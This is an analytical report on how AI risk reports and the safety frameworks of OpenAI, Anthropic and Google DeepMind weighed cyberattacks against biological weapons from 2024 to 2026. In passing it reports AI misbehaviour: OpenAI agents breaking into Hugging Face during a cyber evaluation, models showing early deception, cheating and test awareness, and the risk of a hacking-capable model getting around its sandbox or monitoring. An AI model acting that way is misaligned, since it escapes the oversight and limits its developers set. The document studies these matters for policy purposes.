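# Cyberattacks and biological weapons in AI risk reports, 2024 to 2026

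## What it means for a report to give one risk more weight than another

Governments, AI companies and research institutes publish regular reports on the harm that advanced AI might do. These reports repeatedly cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a cyberattack, someone uses an AI system to break into computers, steal data or shut down services. In the biological case, an AI system helps someone obtain or make a germ or toxin that can kill people. Both risks involve general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write computer programs and answer scientific questions, among other things. In 2023 and 2024, biological weapons were the leading example of how such models might cause mass harm. Whether cyberattacks have since become as prominent depends partly on the evidence and partly on how one reads a report.

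The most relevant series here is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and some thirty countries and several international organisations nominate its advisers. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that biological weapon risks "have taken centre stage" in AI safety summits and in wider discussion of catastrophe. This describes the attention others gave those risks and is not the report's own ranking. The report's chapter on cyberattacks comes before the one on biology.

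### The position around 2024

Biology was the more prominent risk because the possible harm was very large and there was a plausible way for AI to help cause it. Some experts believe that an engineered disease could be far worse than any natural one. The materials are easier to get than those for a nuclear weapon, and much of the information is public. But most people lack the expertise, and even state weapons programmes have failed at mass production, at keeping an agent stable and at dispersing it. An AI model that supplied some of that expertise would allow more people to try. There were early signs that models might do this. When OpenAI tested o1, its newest model in late 2024, evaluators preferred the model's plans for reproducing known biological threats to plans by experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and the company raised its rating of the biological risk from low to medium. But OpenAI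 did not test whether o1 helped novices, and making a weapon takes much more than a good plan. A few months earlier, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024, interim edition) had found no clear current threat from general-purpose AI in biology, so the prominence of biology rested mostly on possible future harm.

Cyberattacks needed no such argument to be listed as a risk. Criminals and states were already breaking into computers before language models existed, so AI only had to make those attacks cheaper or faster. The declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park named cybersecurity among the risks of the most advanced AI. By the first full edition, state-sponsored hacking groups had reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, write scripts and work out how to evade detection. Bengio and the other authors nevertheless called the risk "growing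 but currently limited", since models could handle simple attacks but struggled with complicated ones. OpenAI rated o1 low for cyber risk and medium for biological risk.

### Five signs of weight

The weight of a risk is the importance that a report gives it. No single measurement captures this, but five signs bear on it.

| Sign | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Which risk comes first in chapters, summaries and lists | Editors may have other reasons for the sequence |
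| Length | How much space each risk gets | A larger literature fills more pages |
| Formal tracking | Whether the publisher measures the risk against a threshold | A threshold may have no consequences for years |
| Strength of wording | Terms such as "limited", "growing" or "strong" | The words may grade the evidence and not the danger |
| Action taken | Extra safeguards, restricted access, a delayed release | Some risks are easier to act on than others |

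A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has decided in advance that a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, designates a model "High capability" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. A developer can apply the safeguards without proof that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did so in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its tests found no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. Such a precautionary classification shows serious concern without showing that the danger is real.

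The order in which a report discusses two risks is the weakest sign of which one it gives more weight, because the order can vary within a single report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts its chapter on cyberattacks before its chapter on biological and chemical risks, but its list of key developments since the previous edition reverses that order. So does the press release published the same day, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

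Wording is harder to interpret as a sign of weight, because a writer can be unsure about a danger and still be very worried by it. In October 2025 the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the evidence base on biological risk as "limited and contested". The phrase refers to how much is known and doesn't mean the update gave the risk less weight, since the same sentence warns that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons.

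Action deserves the most attention because it usually requires somebody to give something up, but it is not a direct measure of concern. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that refuses too many cyber requests hampers defenders, who need many of the same methods as attackers. A developer might therefore limit its cyber safeguards for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it thinks cyberattacks are. Biology has a similar problem, since medical research overlaps with weapons research.

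The signs that a report gives one risk more weight than another can conflict. Suppose the second edition of an institute's annual report on AI risks moves the cyber chapter to the front and expands it from five pages to nine, because there were many break-ins to describe that year. The biology chapter drops to second place and shrinks to four pages. But it contains the report's only use of the word "catastrophic", biology is the only risk for which the institute has a threshold, and a company has just withheld a model because of the institute's biological tests. Cyber ranks higher by order and length, but biology ranks higher by tracking, wording and action. It would be a mistake to say simply that the institute now ranks cyber higher, or that nothing has changed.

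### Three grades of evidence

The weight a report gives a risk is separate from the evidence behind it. That evidence falls into three grades, by how close it comes to actual harm: an ability that a system shows in a test, uplift in a controlled comparison (people do better with the system than without it), and observed use. The grades reflect what people know about a risk, not how severe the harm would be.

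A successful test shows that a system can do a certain thing under certain conditions. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, competitors built systems to find flaws in software. Bengio and colleagues report that one system, on its own, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. In a biology test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Neither test involved an attacker or anyone trying to learn from the system.

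Much cyber testing uses capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the contestant must break into a system to reach protected data. Their difficulty varies widely. One AI system placed in the top 3% at picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. A more demanding test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise a whole attack, from entry to final objective. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey by the World Internet Conference, an international body that convenes governments and companies on internet policy, cites tests in which models carried out multi-step attacks on ranges by themselves. These ranges had no active defences, and the testers had given the models explicit instructions and network access, so the results are a poor guide to how models would perform against a network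 monitored by a security team.

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that its maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix it. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and SQLite's makers could then fix it. Finding such a flaw differs from solving a puzzle because nobody has prepared an answer, but it still only demonstrates ability until somebody uses such a flaw in an attack.

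Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from using AI, against a baseline such as internet access alone. An uplift trial measures it by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. The comparison matters because a model may answer every question in an examination correctly and still add little to what a search engine provides. In biology, legal and ethical limits restrict what participants can be asked to do, so researchers replace dangerous tasks with harmless proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine. Readers therefore have to assume that results on the harmless tasks also apply to the dangerous ones. Anthropic found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with the internet alone. Earlier trials, mostly with few participants and older models, had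 found small effects or none.

The corresponding cyber trial would have two groups of beginners attack the same cyber range, with only one group given a model. Bengio and colleagues describe no such trial in their cyber chapter. They compare AI systems with other systems or with human teams, then discuss what attackers have done in practice. Perhaps researchers have felt less need for the trial because real attacks provide some evidence of how much AI helps attackers. That evidence is imperfect, since a real attack has no comparison group and nobody can rerun it without the AI.

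Observed use is the documented use of AI in a real attack. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate, by the developer's own estimate, 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview at the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio cited one such case, the alleged use of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code by a Chinese state-sponsored group, to illustrate how far protection lags behind capability.

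There is no comparable case in biology, such as a police investigation showing that someone had used a model to obtain a pathogen. The World Internet Conference report notes that biological misuse, unlike cyberattacks, has not led to frequent real incidents, and it relies instead on a consensus statement by an international group of experts. Expert judgement is an interpretation of evidence rather than a separate grade of it, so readers should ask whether the experts based it on tests, trials or incidents. The public record is also incomplete, because governments often classify what they know about the use of AI in weapons programmes.

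### What a comparison between reports can bear

The weight given to different risks can be compared fairly only between editions of the same report series. The World Internet Conference report sorts risks into five areas and puts both cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge under "Misuse and Criminal Risks". It also lists the spread of dangerous capabilities under catastrophic risks. The report describes misuse as one of the most pressing concerns, but this doesn't show whether it ranks cyberattacks above biological weapons. Its categories also can't be sensibly matched to the chapters of the International AI Safety Report.

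Scope changes even between editions of the same series. The interim edition by Bengio et al. did not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks because of a lack of scientific work on them. The next edition covered biological and chemical attacks in one chapter, so any growth in that chapter is partly due to the added subject. The 2026 edition was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Cyberattacks and biological weapons could therefore both take up a larger share of the report without anyone having become more worried about either. Inclusion alone is even weaker evidence of concern, since the interim edition covered some misuse risks for completeness, although the evidence suggested that they might not be serious at the time.

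A longer chapter on a risk does not necessarily mean greater concern about it. Writers on cyberattacks can draw on competition results, published flaws and security companies' reports, while those covering biological weapons work with confidential findings and sometimes leave out details to avoid helping attackers. A short biology chapter may therefore reflect limits on what could be published. Incident counts can mislead in a similar way. The OECD's monitor of media reports recorded roughly 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, across all kinds of harm, but changes in press coverage and collection methods can affect these totals, according to the World Internet Conference report. Some of the increase may come from journalists paying closer attention.

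## The International AI Safety Report, May 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report suits a comparison over time because Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start and every edition covers cyberattacks and biological weapons in neighbouring sections. Four documents from the series span the period: the interim edition of May 2024, the first full edition of January 2025, the First Key Update of October 2025 and the second full edition of February 2026. Key updates are short reports published between full editions. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first one that AI was changing too quickly for one publication a year to keep up.

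The International AI Safety Report does not rank the risks it discusses. It summarises existing research, makes no policy recommendations, and does not come from an AI developer with models to restrict. Two of the five signs of weight, formal tracking and action taken, therefore appear only second-hand, in the information it includes about AI companies. The other three, order, length and wording, are the report's own.

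| Sign | Interim edition, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | First Key Update, October 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Cyber first | Cyber first | Biology first | Cyber first in the chapters, biology first in the list of key developments |
| Length (approximate word counts) | Cyber 1 page, biology 2 (560 and 1,140 words) | Cyber 7 pages, biology and chemistry 9 (2,500 and 3,700 words) | Cyber 355 words, biology 390 | Cyber 7 pages, biology and chemistry 7 (2,850 and more than 2,300 words) |
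| Formal tracking by companies | No thresholds in either section | OpenAI's ratings of its o1 model: cyber low, biology medium | Thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks only | Three companies' thresholds for biology and chemistry, none in the cyber chapter |
| Wording on cyber | "No substantial evidence yet" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | "Growing but currently limited" risks | Test performance is "translating into real-world impacts" | "Strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI |
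| Wording on biology | No "clear current threat" | "Growing evidence" that AI lowers some barriers | AI could soon help, on "limited and contested" evidence | "Heightened concerns", with "substantial uncertainty" |
| Action by companies | None in either section | Some developers leave out pathogen data or restrict biological tools | Extra safeguards on new models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge | Extra safeguards for biology; blocked accounts and misuse detection for cyber |

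### Order and length

Cyber comes before biology in all three full texts, so the chapter order gives no sign of a change. The order probably never reflected importance. In the interim edition, Bengio presented the malicious uses of AI as a range, from relatively well-documented ones such as scams to ones that some experts thought might occur in the coming years, such as the misuse of AI's scientific abilities. The sections follow that range, with fake content first, then the manipulation of opinion, cyber and biology, and both full editions kept this sequence. A risk with little evidence would therefore come late even if it were severe.

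The October update puts biology first, but the 2026 edition, published four months later, returns cyber to its old place. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were lead writers of both, so the different order in October probably doesn't reflect a change of mind.

The change is clearer in the lengths of the sections. In the interim edition, the biology section was about twice as long as the cyber section. In January 2025 it was about one and a half times as long, with biology on pages 79 to 88 and cyber on pages 72 to 79. By October 2025 the two were almost equal. In February 2026 each took up seven pages, cyber from 57 to 64 and biology from 64 to 71, and cyber was level or slightly ahead in word count. Between the two full editions, the gap closed mostly because the biology chapter became shorter. The cyber chapter stayed at seven pages and grew by perhaps 350 words.

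Factors other than concern could have produced these figures. One is the addition of chemistry to the biology section in January 2025, which accounts for part of that section's growth from 1,140 to 3,700 words. The cyber section more than quadrupled over the same eight months without adding a subject. If chemistry could be removed from the later counts, cyber's gain relative to biology since 2024 would look larger.

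The narrower scope of the 2026 edition makes it harder to compare with the 2025 edition. In January 2025, the part of the report on risks had thirteen sections on particular risks and filled about 96 pages. In February 2026, it had eight such sections and filled about 52 pages, because the new edition covered only what it calls emerging risks. Cyber's share of those pages rose from about 7% to 13%. Biology's rose from about 9% to 13%, even though it lost two pages. Neither the share nor the page count can establish whether biology gained weight in the report, since the share depends mainly on what was removed.

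Editing may also partly explain why the cyber and biology chapters both have exactly seven pages in 2026. The sections on manipulation and human autonomy are seven pages long too, and every section has the same parts: updates since the last edition, gaps in the evidence, and challenges for policymakers. The January 2025 biology chapter was long partly because it covered weapons development stage by stage, from planning and acquiring materials to mass production and release. The 2026 cyber chapter has a long table of threat types, which includes phishing for comparison, although phishing is outside the chapter's stated scope. Without that table, the 2026 cyber and biology chapters have about the same number of words. Clare and Prunkl also replaced Daniel Privitera as lead writers between the full editions.

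So biology no longer gets the most space, but that is weak evidence that the authors think it matters less. Their wording is better evidence of how important they think it is.

### The wording on cyberattacks

In May 2024, concern about AI in cyberattacks rested mostly on forecasts. Bengio wrote that AI could enable less skilled people to carry out more sophisticated attacks, and could automate the work so that attackers could operate on a larger scale. But the models of the time managed only basic exercises and narrow tasks, such as hacking a website with very poor security. An illustration of this in the interim edition shows a novice hacker giving a model security textbooks and directing it to a website. The model tries one approach after another until an attack works, then returns the details to the hacker. Models failed at tasks with many steps, which require planning, despite researchers'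 consistent efforts to get them to succeed.

By January 2025, the success rate on OpenAI's internal high-school-level hacking exercises had risen from 20% to 43%. Without guidance, though, models could not solve any challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. In the first full edition, Bengio wrote that success at finding software flaws did not carry over to network attacks because a system looking for flaws can usually read the program's source code. An intruder knows little or nothing about the target's inner workings, has to form and test guesses about them, and can fail because of a single wrong character. By then, AI systems had found flaws in real software on their own, but no published system had carried out a real intrusion by itself.

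In the same edition, Bengio argued that AI was likely to favour attackers only under specific conditions. One was that AI automated tasks needed for attack but not the matching defences. The other was that attackers had access to the best systems while some defenders did not. His examples were hospitals, which have small security budgets and a mixture of old networks, and electricity substations, whose operators are slow to adopt new technology because of strict rules. Much of the software in use also predates the AI tools that could check it, and repairs take time, as when the Heartbleed flaw left systems exposed for weeks after a fix was available. This argument explains much of the series' caution. If it is right, a model's skill at hacking is not enough to predict how much more harm there will be, because defenders can use the same skill.

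In the October 2025 update, Bengio wrote that AI's performance on tests was now translating into real-world effects, both harmful and beneficial. He cited Europol, the European Union's police agency, on the spread of malicious language models that make it easier to get into crime. He also cited a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective and efficient by 2027, a phrase meaning 95% to 100% confidence. In some cases, the time to fix a flaw after it was disclosed had shrunk to days.

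Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) went furthest, stating that there was now strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were using AI. Underground markets sold ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security researchers had found experimental malware that contacted an AI service while running and used it to write code that antivirus programs would miss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted that this malware stopped working once the AI provider suspended the attacker's account, and that current models were too large to build into the malware itself.

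The interim edition found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks. The 2026 edition found "strong evidence" that attackers use AI, which includes uses as simple as asking a chatbot to translate a technical paper. Because these are different claims, the two phrases don't show a complete reversal in under two years. The change on automation was smaller: the 2026 edition reported that AI was automating more parts of an attack but could not yet carry out a whole one autonomously.

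The evidence that attackers use AI also comes largely from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The International AI Safety Report attributes the finding about state-linked groups to security analyses by AI developers. These developers can notice misuse of their own models because they see what their customers type, but they are badly placed to say how common misuse is elsewhere. Attackers can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own machines, where no provider can watch them.

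### The wording on biology

The wording about biology became stronger even as cyber gained weight. In the interim edition, Bengio called the possible routes to misuse speculative. AI might widen access to information and expertise, and it might help skilled people make more harmful versions of existing threats or, eventually, new ones. Few studies had compared AI with the internet as a source of help, and their results were mixed. None had examined whether AI helped malicious actors with practical laboratory work.

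The first full edition reported rapid progress on tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, correctly answered 15% of a set of questions about the release of biological weapons, and o1, from September 2024, answered 80%. Accuracy at spotting errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%. However, o1's instructions could leave out essential safety details, such as a warning that an experiment would produce an explosive substance along the way, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work under a model's guidance. Bengio concluded that large-scale risks from near-future models were becoming harder to rule out, and he said almost the same in the chapter on cyberattacks. The two chapters differ most in their account of the present, since the cyber chapter described attackers who were beginning to use AI while the biology chapter described test scores.

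Both chapters were slightly out of date on publication. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and before the report appeared OpenAI announced results for o3, a model with much higher scores in programming and scientific reasoning. In a note at the front, Bengio warned readers to take this into account, observing that earlier advances of this sort had produced more evidence of both cyber and biological risks. A single improvement in general ability can therefore strengthen the report's wording on both.

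In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that controlled studies and new tests suggested AI could give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though they said larger studies were needed to confirm this. The interim edition had addressed nearly the same comparison and found no clear evidence that AI was better than the internet for obtaining pathogens. These two findings are about as directly comparable as any in the series, and they show a large change in its assessment of biological risk.

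The 2026 chapter also gives more attention to specialised AI tools, which are trained on biological data and can predict or design proteins and other molecules. Researchers had used one to design a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first time AI had generated a design on the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. One study found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Chat interfaces are making such tools easier for non-specialists to use, although there has been little research on how much easier.

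Doubt about real attacks remained. Bengio and colleagues cite some experts who think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or gives beginners new abilities. The latter would add far more potential attackers. The available tests mostly assess one tool at a time, but someone making a weapon might combine several, so Bengio and colleagues do not know whether the tests overstate or understate the risk. The "substantial uncertainty" of 2026 is thus about how much a recognised ability matters in practice, whereas in 2024 there was doubt about whether AI gave any additional help at all.

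### The evidence dilemma

In the first full edition, Bengio called the problem that such uncertainty creates for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance suddenly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and in some cases it may be too late to act. Bengio mentioned early warning systems and risk management frameworks as ways to reduce the dilemma. Some require safeguards once new evidence of a risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.

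The dilemma is less severe for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Cyberattackers already use AI, and each documented case gives policymakers a little more evidence of what to expect. In biology, the corresponding evidence would be an attack or a serious attempt at one, and waiting for that would be poor policy even if it were unlikely. In their introduction to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues similarly count cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the subjects with robust empirical evidence. They say that evidence for other risks, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They do not name biology in that passage, but most of the evidence in their biology chapter is of these kinds.

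The dilemma also explains why the International AI Safety Report still covered biology after its scope narrowed. The report concentrated on emerging risks because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest. A risk could therefore keep its chapter partly because so little was known about it. This is another reason not to treat the strength of the evidence for a risk as a measure of the weight this series gives it.

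At the launch in February 2026, Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The new abilities listed in the interview are early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being in a test, which belong to a different risk, the loss of human control over AI. He mentioned cyberattacks as an example of protection lagging behind capability, and concluded that it was now up to policymakers to act. He was not ranking cyberattacks above biological weapons. Transformer's summary of the edition lists the heightened threat of new biological weapons first and the growing use of AI in cyberattacks second.

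### Where biology still leads

The parts of these documents that a busy official is most likely to read give biology at least as much prominence as cyber. The October 2025 update opens with a page of highlights. One is that several leading developers had released their most advanced models with extra safeguards against misuse of the models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. None of the highlights is about cyberattacks, even though the update has a section on them almost as long as the one on biology. This may be because the companies' decisions were a definite event, while hackers' use of AI had grown gradually.

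The 2026 edition's list of key developments includes both risks, with biology first. The biology entry reports that scientific advances had heightened concern, and that several companies added safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The cyber entry reports that more evidence had emerged of AI in real attacks, but it mentions no corresponding decision to release a model under stricter conditions. At least as this series presents it, biology was still prompting more action from companies in February 2026, although there was more evidence of actual misuse in cyber.

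The 2026 cyber chapter is also more cautious than its phrase "strong evidence" suggests. Bengio and colleagues state that nobody knows whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. Recorded attacks have increased, but AI might not be the cause, and improved detection could account for some of the rise. Their table of threat types cites an 87% increase in ransomware and other destructive attacks and a 23% increase in attempts to steal login details. They judge that AI's contribution to this trend was limited and probably secondary to other factors, although some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. They are more confident about phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up information, and consider it very likely that AI contributed to its increase.

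The International AI Safety Report also stated that no one had reported a real-world attack that AI carried out autonomously from start to finish. The nearest case was the intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025, in which people still made the critical decisions. The report attributed this to the models' unreliability over long sequences, in which they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and could not recover from simple errors without help. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so the developer's report only just fell within its period.

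The report's statement about autonomous attacks went out of date in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act with little supervision, broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the break-in in August. The explanation that models cannot keep a long attack going is also out of date, at least for the most capable systems. The break-in does little to reduce the report's uncertainty about the scale of cyberattacks. It involved a developer's own agents in an evaluation that went wrong, and one such case cannot show how many attacks by criminals and states would have failed, or never have started, without AI.

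## The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Bengio and his colleagues could only report what AI companies did with their own models. The companies make these decisions under safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and set a capability threshold and safeguards for each. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. These frameworks, and the system cards that companies publish about new models, are first-hand evidence of what the companies formally track and what action they have taken.

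### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has set thresholds for both cyber and biological risks since its first framework. That framework covered four categories, which Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; model autonomy; and persuasion. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, a condition that o1 met.

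OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It dropped the two lower levels and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research. OpenAI now tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a cyberattack can qualify without killing anyone.

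| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention when connected to equipment | The model finds and exploits zero-day vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
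| Safeguards due at High | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release | The same, plus protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| Safeguards due at Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |

OpenAI can confirm a High rating more easily in cyber than in biology, even if the two dangers are equally real. The cyber threshold is about what the model can do, which a sufficiently realistic test can show directly. Properly establishing that a model meets the biology threshold takes an uplift trial, because that threshold is about uplift.

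The extra safeguard in the cyber column addresses the risk that a model that is good at breaking into computers might also get around the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or the monitoring that OpenAI uses to contain it. OpenAI warned that this could compromise its ability to track and mitigate all the other risks. Skill in biology poses no comparable threat to the company's controls.

OpenAI describes the biological harm at its Critical threshold more concretely than the cyber harm. It says a new agent as dangerous as those in the highest US category of biological threats could cause millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. The cyber entry refers to "catastrophe from unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems, but gives no death toll. Both entries carry the same instruction to halt development, although OpenAI seems to have had more deaths in mind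 for biology.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has never had a formal cyber threshold. Its policy originally relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of increasingly strict safeguards. In the first version, Anthropic mentioned cyberattacks in a tentative sketch of ASL-4, as an area where AI might become the main source of national security risk, but left that level largely undefined.

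Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme. Cyber operations were the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet. Anthropic committed to testing models for cyber capabilities and aimed to set a threshold in a later version.

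The same document contains a reason for treating the two fields differently. Anthropic wrote that, for CBRN-3, there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the greater number of people able to do harm. It wrote that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary for the capabilities still under investigation, for instance because defenders could use similar capabilities. This resembles Bengio's argument that AI favours cyberattackers only under specific conditions.

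Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has never included a cyber threshold, according to its changelog, which goes back to 2023. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds: production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, production of new kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The policy no longer lists cyber operations even as a capability to assess.

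Severity probably explains much of this. Anthropic reserves the policy for catastrophic risks, which it describes as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's threshold, several hundred billion dollars in damage, is much lower. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. He still finds it odd to leave them out of the main threats and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 support his objection, since they gave cyberattacks much more weight than its policy did.

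Anthropic also changed what happens when a model reaches its biological thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 drops the unconditional pause. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. For known kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. For new kinds, it plans to extend protections of that strength to more uses of its models.

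### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has had thresholds for biology and cyber since May 2024 and calls them critical capability levels. The first version of its framework had two for biology, one for helping non-experts develop known threats and one for helping experts develop new ones. It also had two for cyber, one for fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations and one for enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as those that disrupt national infrastructure.

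In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the two biological levels with one for CBRN weapons, which covered help that substantially increased a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The company also redefined its level for help with cyberattacks as reducing the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. In September 2025, it tied both levels to additional expected harm on a severe scale, which made their wording nearly parallel.

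Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. A model reaches it when its test results suggest that a later model might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future. By June 2025, when Google published its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the CBRN alert threshold that August. Google therefore had a formal warning about cyberattacks while OpenAI and Anthropic were strengthening safeguards mainly because of biological risks.

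### Classifications from 2025 to 2026

| Date | Model | Classification | Basis | Safeguards or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, because of CBRN-3 | Precautionary | Classifiers that block dangerous content, and stronger security against theft of the model |
| By June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber alert, below the critical level | Ability shown in tests | More frequent testing and faster work on safeguards |
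| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precautionary | Training to refuse, monitoring of conversations, action against accounts |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN alert, below the critical level | Technical knowledge shown in tests | Extra safeguards as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Precautionary | Monitoring, and fuller access for vetted security professionals |
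| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Short of the threshold for new biological weapons | Company's judgement | Invitation-only access, mainly because of cyber |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Treated as past CB-1, judged short of CB-2 | ASL-3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Precautionary in August, stated as reached in September | Full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers only |
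| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Treated as past CB-1, judged short of CB-2 | The policy sets safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for CB-1 |

Anthropic labels its current chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known kinds of weapon and CB-2 concerns new kinds, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI's first High rating in each field was precautionary. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, or that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the cyber threshold. The two ratings, seven months apart, show when OpenAI stopped being confident that its models were below each threshold. The gap between them therefore does not measure how long cyber ability took to catch up with biological ability.

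Anthropic's 2025 policy included this kind of precaution. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. A model could therefore move up a level because the tests had become too easy. Anthropic (2026) described this happening in biology in its explanation of version 3.0. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

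The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". A precautionary classification can justify a company's own safeguards, but the company admitted that its uncertainty made for a weak case for action by other companies and governments.

### The move to Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI took a precaution with GPT-6 Astra similar to those it had taken with earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had rated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex High without saying, at release, that either had crossed the High threshold. The September announcement is therefore OpenAI's own claim about what Astra can do, not just a precaution.

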